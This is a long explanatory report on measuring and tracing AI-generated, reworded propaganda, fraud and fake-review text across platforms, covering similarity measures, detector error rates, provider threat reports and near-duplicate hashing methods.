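# Tracking reworded AI-generated text across platforms

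## What is tracked and what counts as the same content

Tracking AI-generated text across platforms means estimating how much text from a language model (a program that produces text in reply to instructions) is in circulation, where it has gone and how many people have seen it. For a long time, a monitor could do much of this by searching for copies, because spam and propaganda campaigns reused their wording. An operator can now ask a language model for a hundred versions of one message and post them on X, Telegram and Reddit in three languages, and a search for a phrase from one version may find none of the others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) also note in *TeleTwin* that outsiders hardly ever know for certain which channels on a real platform belong to a campaign, so they have little to test a detection method against.

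The monitor tries to measure how much harmful model output is in circulation and how far it has spread. The harm takes several forms. In an influence campaign, operators pose as ordinary citizens to push a political message. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced comments by supposed Americans about data centres and electricity prices. In fraud, the text opens a conversation meant to end in a payment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists cold-call text messages, fake recruitment messages and romance-scam advertisements. Fake reviews mislead buyers and can damage a competitor. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews and found that unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified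 ones in the week after OpenAI cut prices or released a model. Rewritten news takes readers and revenue from the publishers who did the reporting. In *The power of text similarity in identifying AI-LLM paraphrased documents*, Xylogiannopoulos, Xanthopoulos and colleagues (2025) cite a count of 37 websites that used AI to rewrite articles from CNN, Reuters and others and posted them as their own.

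Before counting any of this, one needs a rule for when two posts are the same thing.

### Four questions of sameness

Two posts may share most of their word sequences, which makes them near-duplicates. They may also make the same claim, come from the same source (the person or organisation running the accounts), or have been produced by the same model. People often confuse these kinds of match, and a count that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

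In an invented example, an operator with several accounts asks a language model for a piece of local news and posts the result: "Harwick library will open on Sundays from March, the town council announced." Six more posts then appear.

| Variant | Where it came from | Same text? | Same claim? | Same source? | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit: "Harwick library will be open on Sundays from March, the town council has announced." | A resident copied the post and touched it up by hand | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
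| Full paraphrase: "Starting in March, residents of Harwick can visit their public library on a Sunday as well, councillors say." | The operator's second account, using the same model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation: "La bibliothèque de Harwick ouvrira le dimanche à partir de mars, a annoncé le conseil municipal." | The operator's third account, using another company's model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
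| Changed name: "Selwick library will open on Sundays from March, the town council announced." | The operator's second account, using the same model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Denial: "Harwick library will not open on Sundays from March, the town council announced." | A council press officer, typing a correction without AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same topic, another claim: "Harwick library lent more children's books this year than last, the librarian said." | A bookseller who happens to use the same model | No | No | No | Yes |

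No two rows have the same pattern. The light edit counts as model output because a person's later changes do not alter where the text came from. A reader who has only the posts can fill in the text and claim columns, but the other two depend on facts that the reader usually cannot see.

Whether reworded text counts as the same content can change what a monitor concludes, as the case of DC Weekly shows. This website posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, every story was copied word for word from another site, apart from a few replaced names. From that day on, searches for snippets of the text found no matches. The researchers could still trace many of the stories because each had the same facts, people and quotations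 as an article published elsewhere on the same day, and carried the same images or video. One story included a notice that it came from OpenAI's GPT-3. A monitor who counted only copied text would have concluded that the site had stopped borrowing in September, when its daily output had actually grown 2.4-fold.

Rewording is older than chatbots. In *That is a Known Lie* (2020), only 27% of matching pairs of claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact scored above 0.25 on a word-based similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

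In *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues (2021) count two messages as matching if one fact-check could serve both. Their annotators compared a warning about a fake picture of the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, with a nearly identical warning about the cricketer Virat Kohli, and rated the pair "very dissimilar". In another pair, one message announced a military presence in Mumbai and a curfew of seven days to two weeks, while the other said Mumbai and Pune would be under military lockdown for ten days. The annotators rated these "somewhat similar", since one fact-check would only partly cover both. A monitor has to decide beforehand whether such partial matches count, because the decision will change the total. *FactReview* (2026), which matches claims about scientific papers, does not match a result under narrow conditions to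 a broader claim if the missing conditions could change whether the claim is true. Under the matching instructions in *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025), a statement and its negation cannot match. That seems right for a measure of harm, since otherwise every correction would make the rumour look more widespread.

Posts can share a topic without making the same claim. Chausson and Ross (2026), in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, observe that a cluster of posts about Covid shows what people are discussing but not what they believe. They define claims broadly, including opinions such as "This World Cup is great" that no fact-check could settle. Claim matching, as fact-checkers use the term, compares checkable assertions, so it would largely miss a campaign that consists only of praise and insults.

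Finding a common source requires evidence other than the message itself. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) linked accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same people or used the same hashtags, links, images and vocabulary, and some of these habits can survive a complete rewording. A source may also publish a lot of material that no model produced, which a count of model output alone would leave out. In its June 2026 investigation, OpenAI found a group of X accounts posting variations on a false story that their ChatGPT data had been stolen. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but the company tied them to a campaign that did use ChatGPT because they kept amplifying that campaign's accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that combined AI-generated posts with copied academic work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI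 says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports on a Russian front organisation in Latin America. Much of what it published was original research by local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

A shared model is weak evidence that two texts have anything else in common. Press offices, students and shopkeepers use the same few models as propagandists do. Operators may also use different models at different points in their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. People also have trouble recognizing AI-written text. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), they picked out AI-written fake reviews no better than chance, and language models did no better than people. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) therefore leaves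 authorship aside and measures signs of coordination.

### What to count

After deciding what counts as the same content, whoever is monitoring must choose which unit to measure. The usual options are posts, clusters of related posts, accounts and views.

Suppose the Harwick operator publishes 200 paraphrases of a claim from 20 accounts, and each post gets 10 views. One popular account, unconnected with the operator, makes the same claim once and gets 50,000 views. The operator's share depends on what is counted, although every count is correct. The operator is responsible for 200 of the 201 posts and 20 of the 21 accounts, but only 2,000 of the 52,000 views, which is less than 4%. A count of clusters gives one, because all 201 posts make the same claim, and it doesn't show the operator's share at all.

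Counts in published work also depend on what is treated as the same content. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reproduces six posts from six X accounts whose text matched a batch of comments from a single ChatGPT account, which makes six posts or accounts but only one source. Chausson and Ross used a language model to extract claims from samples of tweets about the 2020 US election. It produced 15,871 claims, many of them reworded repeats. The researchers then grouped similar claims by computer and reviewed the result by hand, which left 594 in the final catalogue.

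Clusters are the least stable of these units because their number depends on settings that researchers choose. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, grouped 132,923 election posts from the day of a 2024 US presidential debate by similarity of meaning. They discarded every cluster with fewer than 60 posts because they inspected the smaller ones and judged that they lacked a coherent theme. A standard formula would have set the minimum at about 12. This left 109 clusters containing 9,586 posts, about 7% of the total. There may be good reasons for a minimum of 60, but it leaves a campaign of 40 rewordings uncounted.

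The natural unit to track also differs by platform. On Telegram it is the channel, a feed that broadcasts to subscribers. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from only 195 channels.

The sensible unit to count depends on the harm. Each fake review affects a firm's rating, so the post is a reasonable unit for reviews. Views are a better measure for influence campaigns. Most of the posts that OpenAI found in June 2026 had drawn little or no visible engagement, so counting them gives almost no indication of their effect. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes reduced exposure to deceptive content among its targets for judging a defence. Views are still only a proxy, because someone who scrolled past a post may not have read it, let alone believed it.

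### Similarity as a number

Since rewording defeats a search for words, most methods that try to match meaning use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that represents a text. A trained model computes the list in such a way that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when one pictures them as arrows:

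cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The monitor then sets a threshold, say 0.8, and counts every pair at or above it as a match. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) states this rule and lists the near misses that a strict matcher should reject, including negations and sentences with the subject and object swapped.

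Cosine similarity depends on wording as well as meaning. Jaccard similarity measures wording alone. It is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Compared with the original Harwick sentence, the denial scores highest at 12/13, or 0.92, followed by the light edit at 12/14, or 0.86. The full paraphrase scores 4/26, or 0.15, barely more than the unrelated claim about children's books at 3/22, or 0.14.

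Embeddings often fail to distinguish a claim from its opposite. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a widely used embedding model, to compare other sentences with "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81 for similarity, higher than "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which scored 0.78. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed by two words scored 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

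Frias (2026) argues in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that people reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but replace nearly all of its words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's test texts, reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewrites about 0.06. Frias also found similarity thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95 in working software, so there is no agreed threshold.

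The weakness does not seem inherent to embeddings. Frias's samples were small, and the two best embedding models separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when Frias held word overlap constant. After Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet on negated and hedged sentences, the hoax sentence's score fell to 0.39 and the restatement's rose to 0.85. Still, a monitor who uses a standard embedding model with a fixed threshold should expect some of the matches to be denials. If many people are denying a rumour, denials could make up a large part of the count.

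### Measuring a detector's errors

Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 posts, of which 100 make the library claim. The base rate, the true share of matching items, is 1%. A detector flags 110 posts, 80 of them correctly. Its recall is 80%, because it found 80 of the 100 true matches. Its precision is 80/110, or 73%. Its false positive rate is 30 out of the 9,900 non-matching posts, or 0.3%. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to mix up. A detector can wrongly flag only 0.3% of non-matching posts and still be wrong in more than a quarter of its flags.

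Precision depends heavily on what share of the texts are paraphrases, so precision measured in a test may not hold on a live platform. Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues built a detector for ChatGPT paraphrases of known news articles and tested it on 2,224 BBC articles and 2,224 paraphrases of them. On this evenly split set, it reached a recall of 96.21%, a false positive rate of 3.75% and a precision of 96.25%. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same in a stream of 10,000 texts with 100 paraphrases, the detector would catch 96 of them and raise about 371 false alarms, and precision would fall to roughly 21%.

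Matching pairs are usually rare in this work. Kazemi and colleagues used embeddings to select likely matches for most of the message pairs they had annotated, yet annotators judged only 15% of the English pairs and 6% of the Bengali pairs to be very similar. A monitor who knows a detector's error rates can at least partly correct the total for them.

Recall is harder to measure than precision, since it requires looking for what the detector missed. *FactReview* reports a precision of 96.4% and a recall of 94.1% from an audit of 600 candidate pairs, which deliberately included pairs that the system had rejected. However, a similarity search had picked the candidates, so a true match that the search missed would not lower the reported recall. Which kind of error matters more depends on the purpose. Xiong and colleagues write that missed items allow the harm to grow, while false alarms erode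 users' trust.

### Who can monitor

The model provider has its own users' prompts and outputs and can work outward from a suspicious account, but it has no record of what another company's model produced. The platform has every post and the associated account data, but it usually doesn't know how users wrote the posts. Outside researchers have what the platform makes public, which varies widely. On Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis could store the text, time, view count and forward count of every message in their channels. Lerman and colleagues never saw the reviews that Trustpilot had already removed, which is one reason they could not estimate what share of all reviews came from AI.

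## Starting from the model provider's records

Providers can start with a suspicious account and work outward, so much of the public evidence about real campaigns comes from threat reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on accounts they have banned.

### From a banned account to public posts

An investigation begins with an account that seems to break the provider's rules. The first clue sometimes comes from outside, as when a lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate a probably Russian user who wrote articles for African news sites. OpenAI (2025) favours patterns of behaviour over single exchanges as evidence, which makes sense because anyone could request five comments about electricity prices. Investigators read the account's stored prompts and outputs, then search public platforms for the outputs. They may pass what they find to platforms, authorities and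 researchers as indicators, which are details such as account names, web addresses and unusual hashtags that help others find the same operation.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a case it called Fish Food. It had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The company does not explain how it first noticed the accounts. The users typically wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of these posts appeared under the Rybar name. The main user also asked for batches of English comments. Investigators found exact copies of many of these comments on X and Telegram, posted by accounts with no declared tie to Rybar.

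The six matching X posts that Help Net Security reproduced came from this case. A single prompt had produced them and a seventh post, which the investigators did not find. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the posts came from one prompt. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. Six posts are a small sample for that conclusion.

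The seventh tweet may never have gone out, or someone may have reworded or deleted it. A search for exact copies can't distinguish these possibilities. Operators do edit ChatGPT's text. In two other cases from the same report, someone had removed the em dashes from the published articles, in one case leaving a garbled sentence. The number of posts a provider finds this way is therefore a minimum.

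OpenAI doesn't say whether it shared indicators from Fish Food, but an earlier case shows what others can do with a published report. In June 2025, the company exposed Sneer Review, an operation probably run from China that generated posts and comments for several platforms. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study from the network analysis company Graphika, then found X accounts using the same tactic in both pro-China and anti-China campaigns. Other accounts supported Russia, the Iranian opposition or India's ruling party. Because the campaigns contradicted each other, the researchers thought a commercial firm was probably posting for several clients at once.

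Prompts can also lead investigators to text that the provider's model did not write. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI then found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot alongside memes that its models did not appear to have made. Few people had seen them, but the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the investigators probably saw only what was left.

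### Grading an operation's reach

OpenAI often grades an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI's investigations team. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories based on how many platforms and communities an operation reached and who amplified it. The table adds examples that OpenAI has graded. The October 2026 grades come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

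| Category | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operation stayed in one community on one platform | Chinese campaign about US tariffs and technology, June 2026 |
| 2 | It reached one community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Iranian social media comments, October 2026 |
| 3 | It reached several communities on several platforms | Fish Food, February 2026 |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplified it | Articles from the same Iranian operation |
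| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplified it | Russian front organisation in Latin America, October 2026 |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence | None of these cases |

Researchers can apply the scale as soon as they find an operation, because it relies on public evidence. Brookings notes that researchers don't have to measure whether the people targeted changed their behaviour. A grade therefore can't show whether that behaviour changed.

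A higher grade also doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI put an operation in Argentina at the low end of category 4 because regional news outlets appeared to have published some of its articles. The operation's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI put Fish Food in category 3, although one of its tweets had over 150,000 views.

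A bigger problem for tracking model output is that the grade covers the whole operation, however little of it a model wrote. The Russian front organisation is the only operation that OpenAI has placed in category 5. According to Bot Mutiny, the group's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. The category 5 grade is therefore almost no guide to how far ChatGPT's text spread.

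Some operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral and fits poorly where operators build relationships or join a community. It also fits harassment poorly, because a campaign meant to wear down a few people could succeed with very few views. The Chinese user's status reports recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. That looks like failure if judged by reach, but the user also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up under the pressure. OpenAI could not verify all of this.

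### Volume, quality and reach in Graphika's study

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine publicly documented campaigns to see what AI had changed. They found that the campaigns were producing more content, and faster, but that the quality remained low. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake news sites, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its operators sometimes left their AI prompts in the published articles. Judging by visible engagement, the researchers concluded that the campaigns had reached few people outside their own networks.

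I would put more trust in the findings on volume and quality than in the one on reach.

Shadow Play, a pro-China network of YouTube channels, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged that it had not attracted organic engagement, because some of its videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Many of the views may also have been fake, but 120 million is hard to dismiss, and people often watch videos without commenting. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also report that the French agency VIGINUM considered CopyCop highly visible, even though its posts received minimal engagement.

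The sample is also biased, because broken grammar and leftover prompts help researchers catch campaigns, so the documented ones are probably clumsier than the rest. The Iranian operation of October 2026 was more polished. Antoniuk reports that its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, which they pitched to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Roughly a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operation's social media comments drew little attention, so Graphika's finding on reach still seems to hold for mass commenting. Bot Mutiny describes the same pattern across the 30 influence operations that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years. Those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

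### Searching from a post back to the records

A provider can also start from a suspect post, such as one sent by a journalist, and search its stored outputs for a match. It computes the post's embedding, compares it with the embeddings of the stored outputs and reviews any that score above a threshold. Because the comparison is by meaning, it can find an output that someone later reworded. Unlike watermarking, this method doesn't require any change to how the model writes.

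In 2023, Krishna and colleagues tested this on a database of 15 million outputs and detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones. Sadasivan and colleagues found that the method missed more when they paraphrased a text several times in succession. Providers do not seem to have published a test on archives of their own size, which matters because false matches multiply with the number of stored outputs:

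expected false matches per post ≈ N × p

If a provider compares a post with all N of its stored outputs, the expected number of false matches is Np, where p is the chance that a single comparison produces one. With a billion outputs and a p of one in a million, each post would produce about 1,000 false matches. Even with a p of one in a billion, the expected number would be one per post. To reduce it to 0.01, p would have to be one in 100 billion.

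The 1% false-positive rate in the 2023 result came from searching 15 million outputs. If comparisons were independent, that rate would imply a false-match probability p of about 0.7 in a billion per comparison. With the same threshold and a billion outputs, each human-written post would have 0.67 expected false matches, and about half of all such posts would match something. OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, so a billion outputs is less than a day's worth. A provider could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more of the reworded text it was looking for.

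Real comparisons are not independent. A short, generic post such as "Congratulations to the whole team!" will match many outputs, while a long post with unusual details may match none by accident. The formula is still useful for showing that searching everything at once risks accidental matches.

Investigators can reduce false matches by searching fewer outputs. If they already suspect a few accounts with 10,000 stored outputs between them, a p of one in a million gives only 0.01 expected false matches per post. They can also discard any output that the model produced after the post appeared. The reverse search is therefore more useful for extending an investigation than for screening a whole platform.

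Even a genuine match may lead the provider to a reader of the post rather than its source. The user may have pasted in someone else's post and asked for a translation.

The search can only cover records the provider still has. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept business customers' API logs for up to 30 days, and approved customers could have it store no prompts or outputs. Anthropic announced that year that it would keep consumers' chats for five years if they allowed training on them, and otherwise for 30 days. If a campaign is discovered after three months, the provider may have no records of it left. The post may also have come from another company's model, or from an open-weight model, which operators can run on their own computers without leaving any provider records. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the post.

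Longer retention would help the search, but the provider would have to store the private conversations of a very large number of people to find a few operators. When a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in 2025 as evidence in a copyright case, the company objected on privacy grounds. Storing only embeddings is a partial safeguard at best, because researchers have reconstructed short texts from them.

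Opening the search to everyone would also create a privacy problem. If anyone could submit a text and learn whether it matched, an employer could check whether an anonymous complaint had come from ChatGPT. Restricting the search to the provider's own investigators would avoid this, but outsiders would then be unable to verify the results.

### What providers choose to publish

Threat reports contain only what a provider looked for, found and decided to publish. Anthropic states in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A company's interests may also influence what it publishes. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 report to campaigns about data centres, US technology policy and OpenAI itself, although it found no meaningful spread beyond the campaigns' own activity. It argued that the campaigns mattered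 because they revealed what Chinese operators were trying out. That may be true, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to publicize them because it depends on data centres.

This makes the reports a poor basis for estimating how common such operations are. OpenAI's count of 30 covers only the operations it exposed, and if the number rises next year, the company may simply have hired more investigators. The operators' own records also need checking. Bot Mutiny notes that the Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

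The objection is weaker against the individual cases. A provider can connect a post to the prompt behind it, and can also see requests the model refused and drafts nobody posted. Social media companies can detect an operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic writes, in a passage quoted by WDBO, that it may see one "while the operation is still being built".

Outsiders can usually confirm that a published post exists, but not that a particular ChatGPT account produced it. Providers could make their reports more useful by stating how many accounts they reviewed and how they chose the cases. They could also release the full batches of generated text, including outputs they never found posted publicly. Other researchers could then search for reworded versions that the provider missed.

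## Finding near-copies by word overlap

A monitor without a provider's records has to work from public text, perhaps starting with a few posts reproduced in a threat report. The cheapest way to find more is to search for posts that share most of their word sequences with the known ones. AI developers use the same technique to remove repeated pages from training data, so the software is fast and free, and much of the testing has been done for that purpose.

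### Cutting posts into word sequences

Before comparing posts, a monitor normalises them by removing trivial differences, which can greatly change the result. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese-language accounts in the stream of posts that X classifies as Japanese. They removed emoji, links, mentions of other users, spaces and invisible characters, and converted letters to lower case. After that, 65.6 million posts shared a single wording. Only 2,327 of those posts had matched exactly beforehand.

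The monitor then cuts each text into overlapping sequences of a few words, called shingles or n-grams. Cut into three-word sequences, "Harwick library will open on Sundays" becomes "Harwick library will", "library will open", "will open on" and "open on Sundays". Jaccard similarity works as it does for single words, but counts sequences instead.

The full Harwick sentence has 10 three-word sequences and its light edit has 12. They share 7 of the 15 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 7/15, or 0.47, although the resident added only the words "be" and "has". Each added word breaks up every original sequence it falls inside. The full paraphrase shares no three-word sequence with the original, so its similarity is 0.

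### Searching millions of posts

A million posts make about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to compare one by one. MinHash reduces the work by shortening each text to a signature of fixed length. A hash function turns every word sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Among all the distinct sequences in two texts, each is equally likely to have received the smallest number, and the texts have the same minimum only if that sequence occurs in both. The chance of this is the Jaccard similarity itself:

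P(same minimum) = shared sequences / all distinct sequences

The program uses 112 hash functions to compute a signature of 112 numbers for each text. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the Jaccard similarity of the two texts, with a standard error of about 0.04 when the true value is 0.72.

Locality-sensitive hashing then picks out the pairs worth comparing. The program divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and treats two texts as a candidate match if they agree on every number in at least one band. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) sets out the probability. If two texts have similarity s, all r numbers in a given band agree with probability s^r. The band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. This leaves

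P(candidate match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, used 14 bands of 8 hash values to remove repeated articles from a collection of Armenian news. With this setting, a pair of articles with a similarity of 0.9 has a 99.96% chance of becoming a candidate. The chance is 65% at 0.72 and 0.1% at 0.3. It rises steeply around a similarity of 0.72, which is (1/b)^(1/r) for b = 14 bands of r = 8 hash values.

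Some systems check candidate pairs before accepting them as matches. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a system that also uses 14 bands of 8, but accepts only pairs whose signatures indicate a similarity above 0.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes calculating the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and requiring 0.95. These checks remove false candidates, but they can't recover pairs that never shared a band, which include about a third of pairs with a similarity of 0.72.

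The table applies the 14-band setting to the Harwick posts.

| Sequence length | Similarity of light edit | Similarity of denial | Similarity of full paraphrase | Chance that the light edit becomes a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 99% |
| 2 words | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0 | 21% |
| 3 words | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0 | 3% |
| 5 words | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.06% |

Arakelyan and colleagues used five-word sequences, which suit long news articles because unrelated articles rarely share them. On a post of a dozen words, the same setting would almost certainly miss a copy with two added words. More permissive bands could find that lightly edited copy, but no choice of bands could find the full paraphrase with sequences of two or more words, because the texts share none.

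SimHash is a slightly newer alternative to MinHash that compresses a text into a string of bits, often 64. A hash function gives each word sequence its own 64 bits. For each of the 64 positions, the program adds one for every sequence with a 1 there and subtracts one for every sequence with a 0. The final bit is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Similar texts end up with similar strings, so the program compares them by counting the bits that differ. Each bit records which side of a random plane the text falls on, and the probability that two texts differ on a bit is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. With three-word sequences, the Harwick sentence and its light edit would differ on about 18 of 64 bits, and two texts with nothing in common would differ on about 32. SimHash is compact and quick, but it depends on shared sequences just as MinHash does.

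### How many copies word overlap misses

To measure recall, researchers need a collection in which they know every true copy. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues built one from old American newspapers for *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022). Local papers took many of their stories from news agencies and then shortened or edited them. Because the copies appeared within a short time of each other, annotators could find them by reading every front-page article that 973 newspapers printed on four days in 1930, 1955 and 1974. Together with additional training material, these articles form the NEWS-COPY dataset, which contains 27,210 articles and 122,876 duplicate pairs. Two articles count as duplicates if they come from the same original article, however heavily an editor cut it, but an article updated with later news counts as a different one.

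The true duplicates had little wording in common. Their average Jaccard similarity was 30% for three-word sequences, and 19% of the pairs shared no ten-word sequence at all. Some of the mismatches arose because scanning software misread the old print. Social media posts don't have scanning errors, so the figures may overstate how much light editing reduces overlap. But the editors were mostly cutting text, while a language model can replace nearly all of the wording.

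Silcock and colleagues scored each method with the Adjusted Rand Index, which compares its clusters with the annotators' clusters. For every pair of articles, it checks whether both groupings put the two together or both keep them apart. Only about one pair in 1,800 in the test set was a true duplicate, so a program that matched nothing would be right about more than 99.9% of pairs. The index corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

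ARI = 100 × (agreement − chance agreement) / (maximum agreement − chance agreement)

A program that matched nothing would score 0, and a perfect one would score 100. MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing scored 73.7. Calculating the word overlap of every pair raised the score only to 75.0, so most of the errors come from relying on word overlap and few from MinHash's shortcuts. An embedding model trained on labelled duplicates scored 91.5. Adding a second neural model, which processed both texts in each of the closest pairs together, raised the score to 93.7.

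In these results, the embedding model beat word overlap only after extra training. Before that training, the same kind of model scored 70, slightly below hashing. A monitor who uses a standard model without that training may therefore get worse clusters of near-copies than hashing would give, and embeddings also tend to confuse claims with denials.

Google researchers built RETSim, a small neural model meant to replace MinHash (Zhang, Vallis and colleagues, 2023). They trained it to place a text close to versions of itself in which letters, words or sentences had been inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped. In a test across 41 languages, they altered texts in these ways and used each method to search for the original. RETSim ranked the original first 97.7% of the time, compared with 53.8% for MinHash. MinHash did poorly on short texts, and its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added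 typing errors. Its score in Chinese was 17.2%, probably because the test split texts into words and Chinese doesn't separate words with spaces.

RETSim's lead was smaller on NEWS-COPY, where it scored 83.1 against 78.3 for MinHash and 69.5 for SimHash. Zhang and colleagues had retuned MinHash, which raised its score almost five points above the one Silcock and colleagues reported. A new detector can look better than it is if its developers compare it with a badly tuned alternative. Zhang and colleagues also left out of their comparison the embedding model trained on NEWS-COPY's own articles, which scored 91.5, well above RETSim.

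RETSim seems most useful against spammers who disguise copies. The researchers tested it on 5,252 emails from 196 spam campaigns that had got past a spam filter with tricks such as lookalike letters, invisible characters and random padding. It scored 74.7 on the Adjusted Rand Index, compared with 57.1 for SimHash. However, RETSim ran 46 times slower than MinHash on an ordinary processor. It also wasn't trained to recognise full paraphrases, so these results can't be assumed to hold for campaigns that a language model has reworded.

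More recent work tries to combine the two approaches. *SemHash-LLM* (Fang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) hashes both embeddings and character sequences, and sends the roughly 3% of pairs that remain doubtful to a language model. This could catch paraphrases that MinHash misses, but because it relies partly on embeddings, it may confuse a claim with its denial.

### Shared wording in AI-paraphrased news

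Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues report that shared word patterns identify BBC articles paraphrased by ChatGPT with 96% accuracy, without any neural detector. They found this shared wording between different ChatGPT paraphrases, but not much of it between the paraphrases and the originals, so their result may not contradict the findings above.

The researchers start with a suspect article and the original it may have copied. If the two overlap heavily, they treat the suspect as a copy. Otherwise, they ask ChatGPT for a fresh paraphrase of the original and compare it with both texts. They repeat the comparison for shared sequences of each length from 3 to 15 words. Each length counts as a vote for ChatGPT if the fresh paraphrase is closer to the suspect than to the original, and as a vote against if it is closer to the original. If there are more votes for than against, the method attributes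 the suspect to ChatGPT.

The vote can be close, as it was for one business article of 813 words, which ChatGPT paraphrased twice, in 354 and 395 words. Sequences of 3 to 6 words gave four votes against ChatGPT. But the two paraphrases happened to share a run of 12 words, so lengths 7 to 12 gave six votes in favour, and the method reached the right answer by two votes. A short post would rarely contain such a long shared run.

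The test set supports only fairly narrow conclusions. The articles date from 2004 and 2005, and all the suspect texts came from one plain instruction to paraphrase. For the negative cases, Google's Gemini paraphrased the same articles. The experiment therefore shows that ChatGPT tends to repeat its own word choices when it paraphrases an article twice, and that Gemini's word choices differ from ChatGPT's. This finding is useful because RADAR, a general detector of AI-written text, classified almost all of the ChatGPT paraphrases as human.

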